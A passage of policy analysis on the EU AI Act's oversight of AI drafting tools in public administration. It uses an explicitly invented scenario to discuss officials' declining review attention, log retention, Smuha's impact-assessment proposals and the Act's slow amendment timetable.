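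If the drafts have improved, officials should change fewer of them, so an acceptance rate of 98% does not prove that officials have stopped reviewing them carefully. An office could test this by mixing 50 deliberately flawed drafts in with the real ones each year. If officials caught 40 of them in 2028 and 10 in 2038, they would be reviewing drafts much less carefully, however good the real ones had become. The test would take staff time, and the office would have to make sure that no flawed draft reached a citizen.

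This example has the same problem with baselines. Offices must keep the logs of a high-risk system for at least six months. In the invented case, the acceptance rate rises by 1.4 points in six months and by 28 points over ten years, so an office that kept logs only for the minimum period would have no record of the trend. Keeping anonymous yearly totals would preserve that record with almost no effort, and would avoid the burden and privacy risk of keeping the full logs for ten years.

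Smuha's own proposals for public offices go further. Before an administration designed or bought an AI system, it would publish an assessment of the system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and invite comments. Once the system was in use, the administration would evaluate it regularly and publish at least the results of independent audits. She takes the model from environmental law, where the public can comment on a project without having to show personal harm. She also wants people to be able to challenge a decision in court without showing such harm.

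Lawmakers have since adopted something partly similar. Article 85 of the final Act gives citizens a right to complain to the national authority, which the 2021 proposal lacked. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems, but it does not provide for public comment and deals with one system at a time. If 500 offices each adopted a drafting tool, each could honestly report that its own citizens had lost very little, even if the combined loss was large.

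The full version of Smuha's proposal would delay every purchase and burden small councils most. She admits that democracy and the rule of law are harder to measure than air pollution, and suggests breaking them down into more concrete elements, as existing rule-of-law indices do. The share of flawed drafts that officials catch could be one such element.

Extending the high-risk rules to all public decisions would take new legislation. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list by itself, but only within the areas already listed and only because of risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The route for bigger changes is Article 112, which requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Act periodically and propose amendments if necessary.

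The review could also consider changes on the voters' side. CMPF suggests that the Commission reconsider whether social networks' recommender systems should count as high-risk, as the European Parliament originally wanted. By analogy, lawmakers could also classify as high-risk the assistants that many people use for political information. But the Parliament's idea did not survive the negotiations, and companies would resist at least as strongly if the rule covered general-purpose assistants.

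Adding all public decisions to the high-risk list would impose all the high-risk requirements on thousands of offices, many of which use drafting tools for routine letters. A narrower amendment could require offices above a certain size to test their officials' attention and publish the results. That would cost much less, and researchers could combine the results from different offices.

Either way, the timetable is slow. Under the schedule lawmakers set in 2024, the first full evaluation is due by August 2029 and the next by August 2033. In the invented case, 9% of voters rely only on assistants at the first evaluation and 25% at the second. The AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force. If the Commission proposed an amendment in August 2033 and it moved at the same speed, it would become law in late 2036, when 37% of voters would rely only on assistants and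 officials would be changing about 8 drafts in 100.
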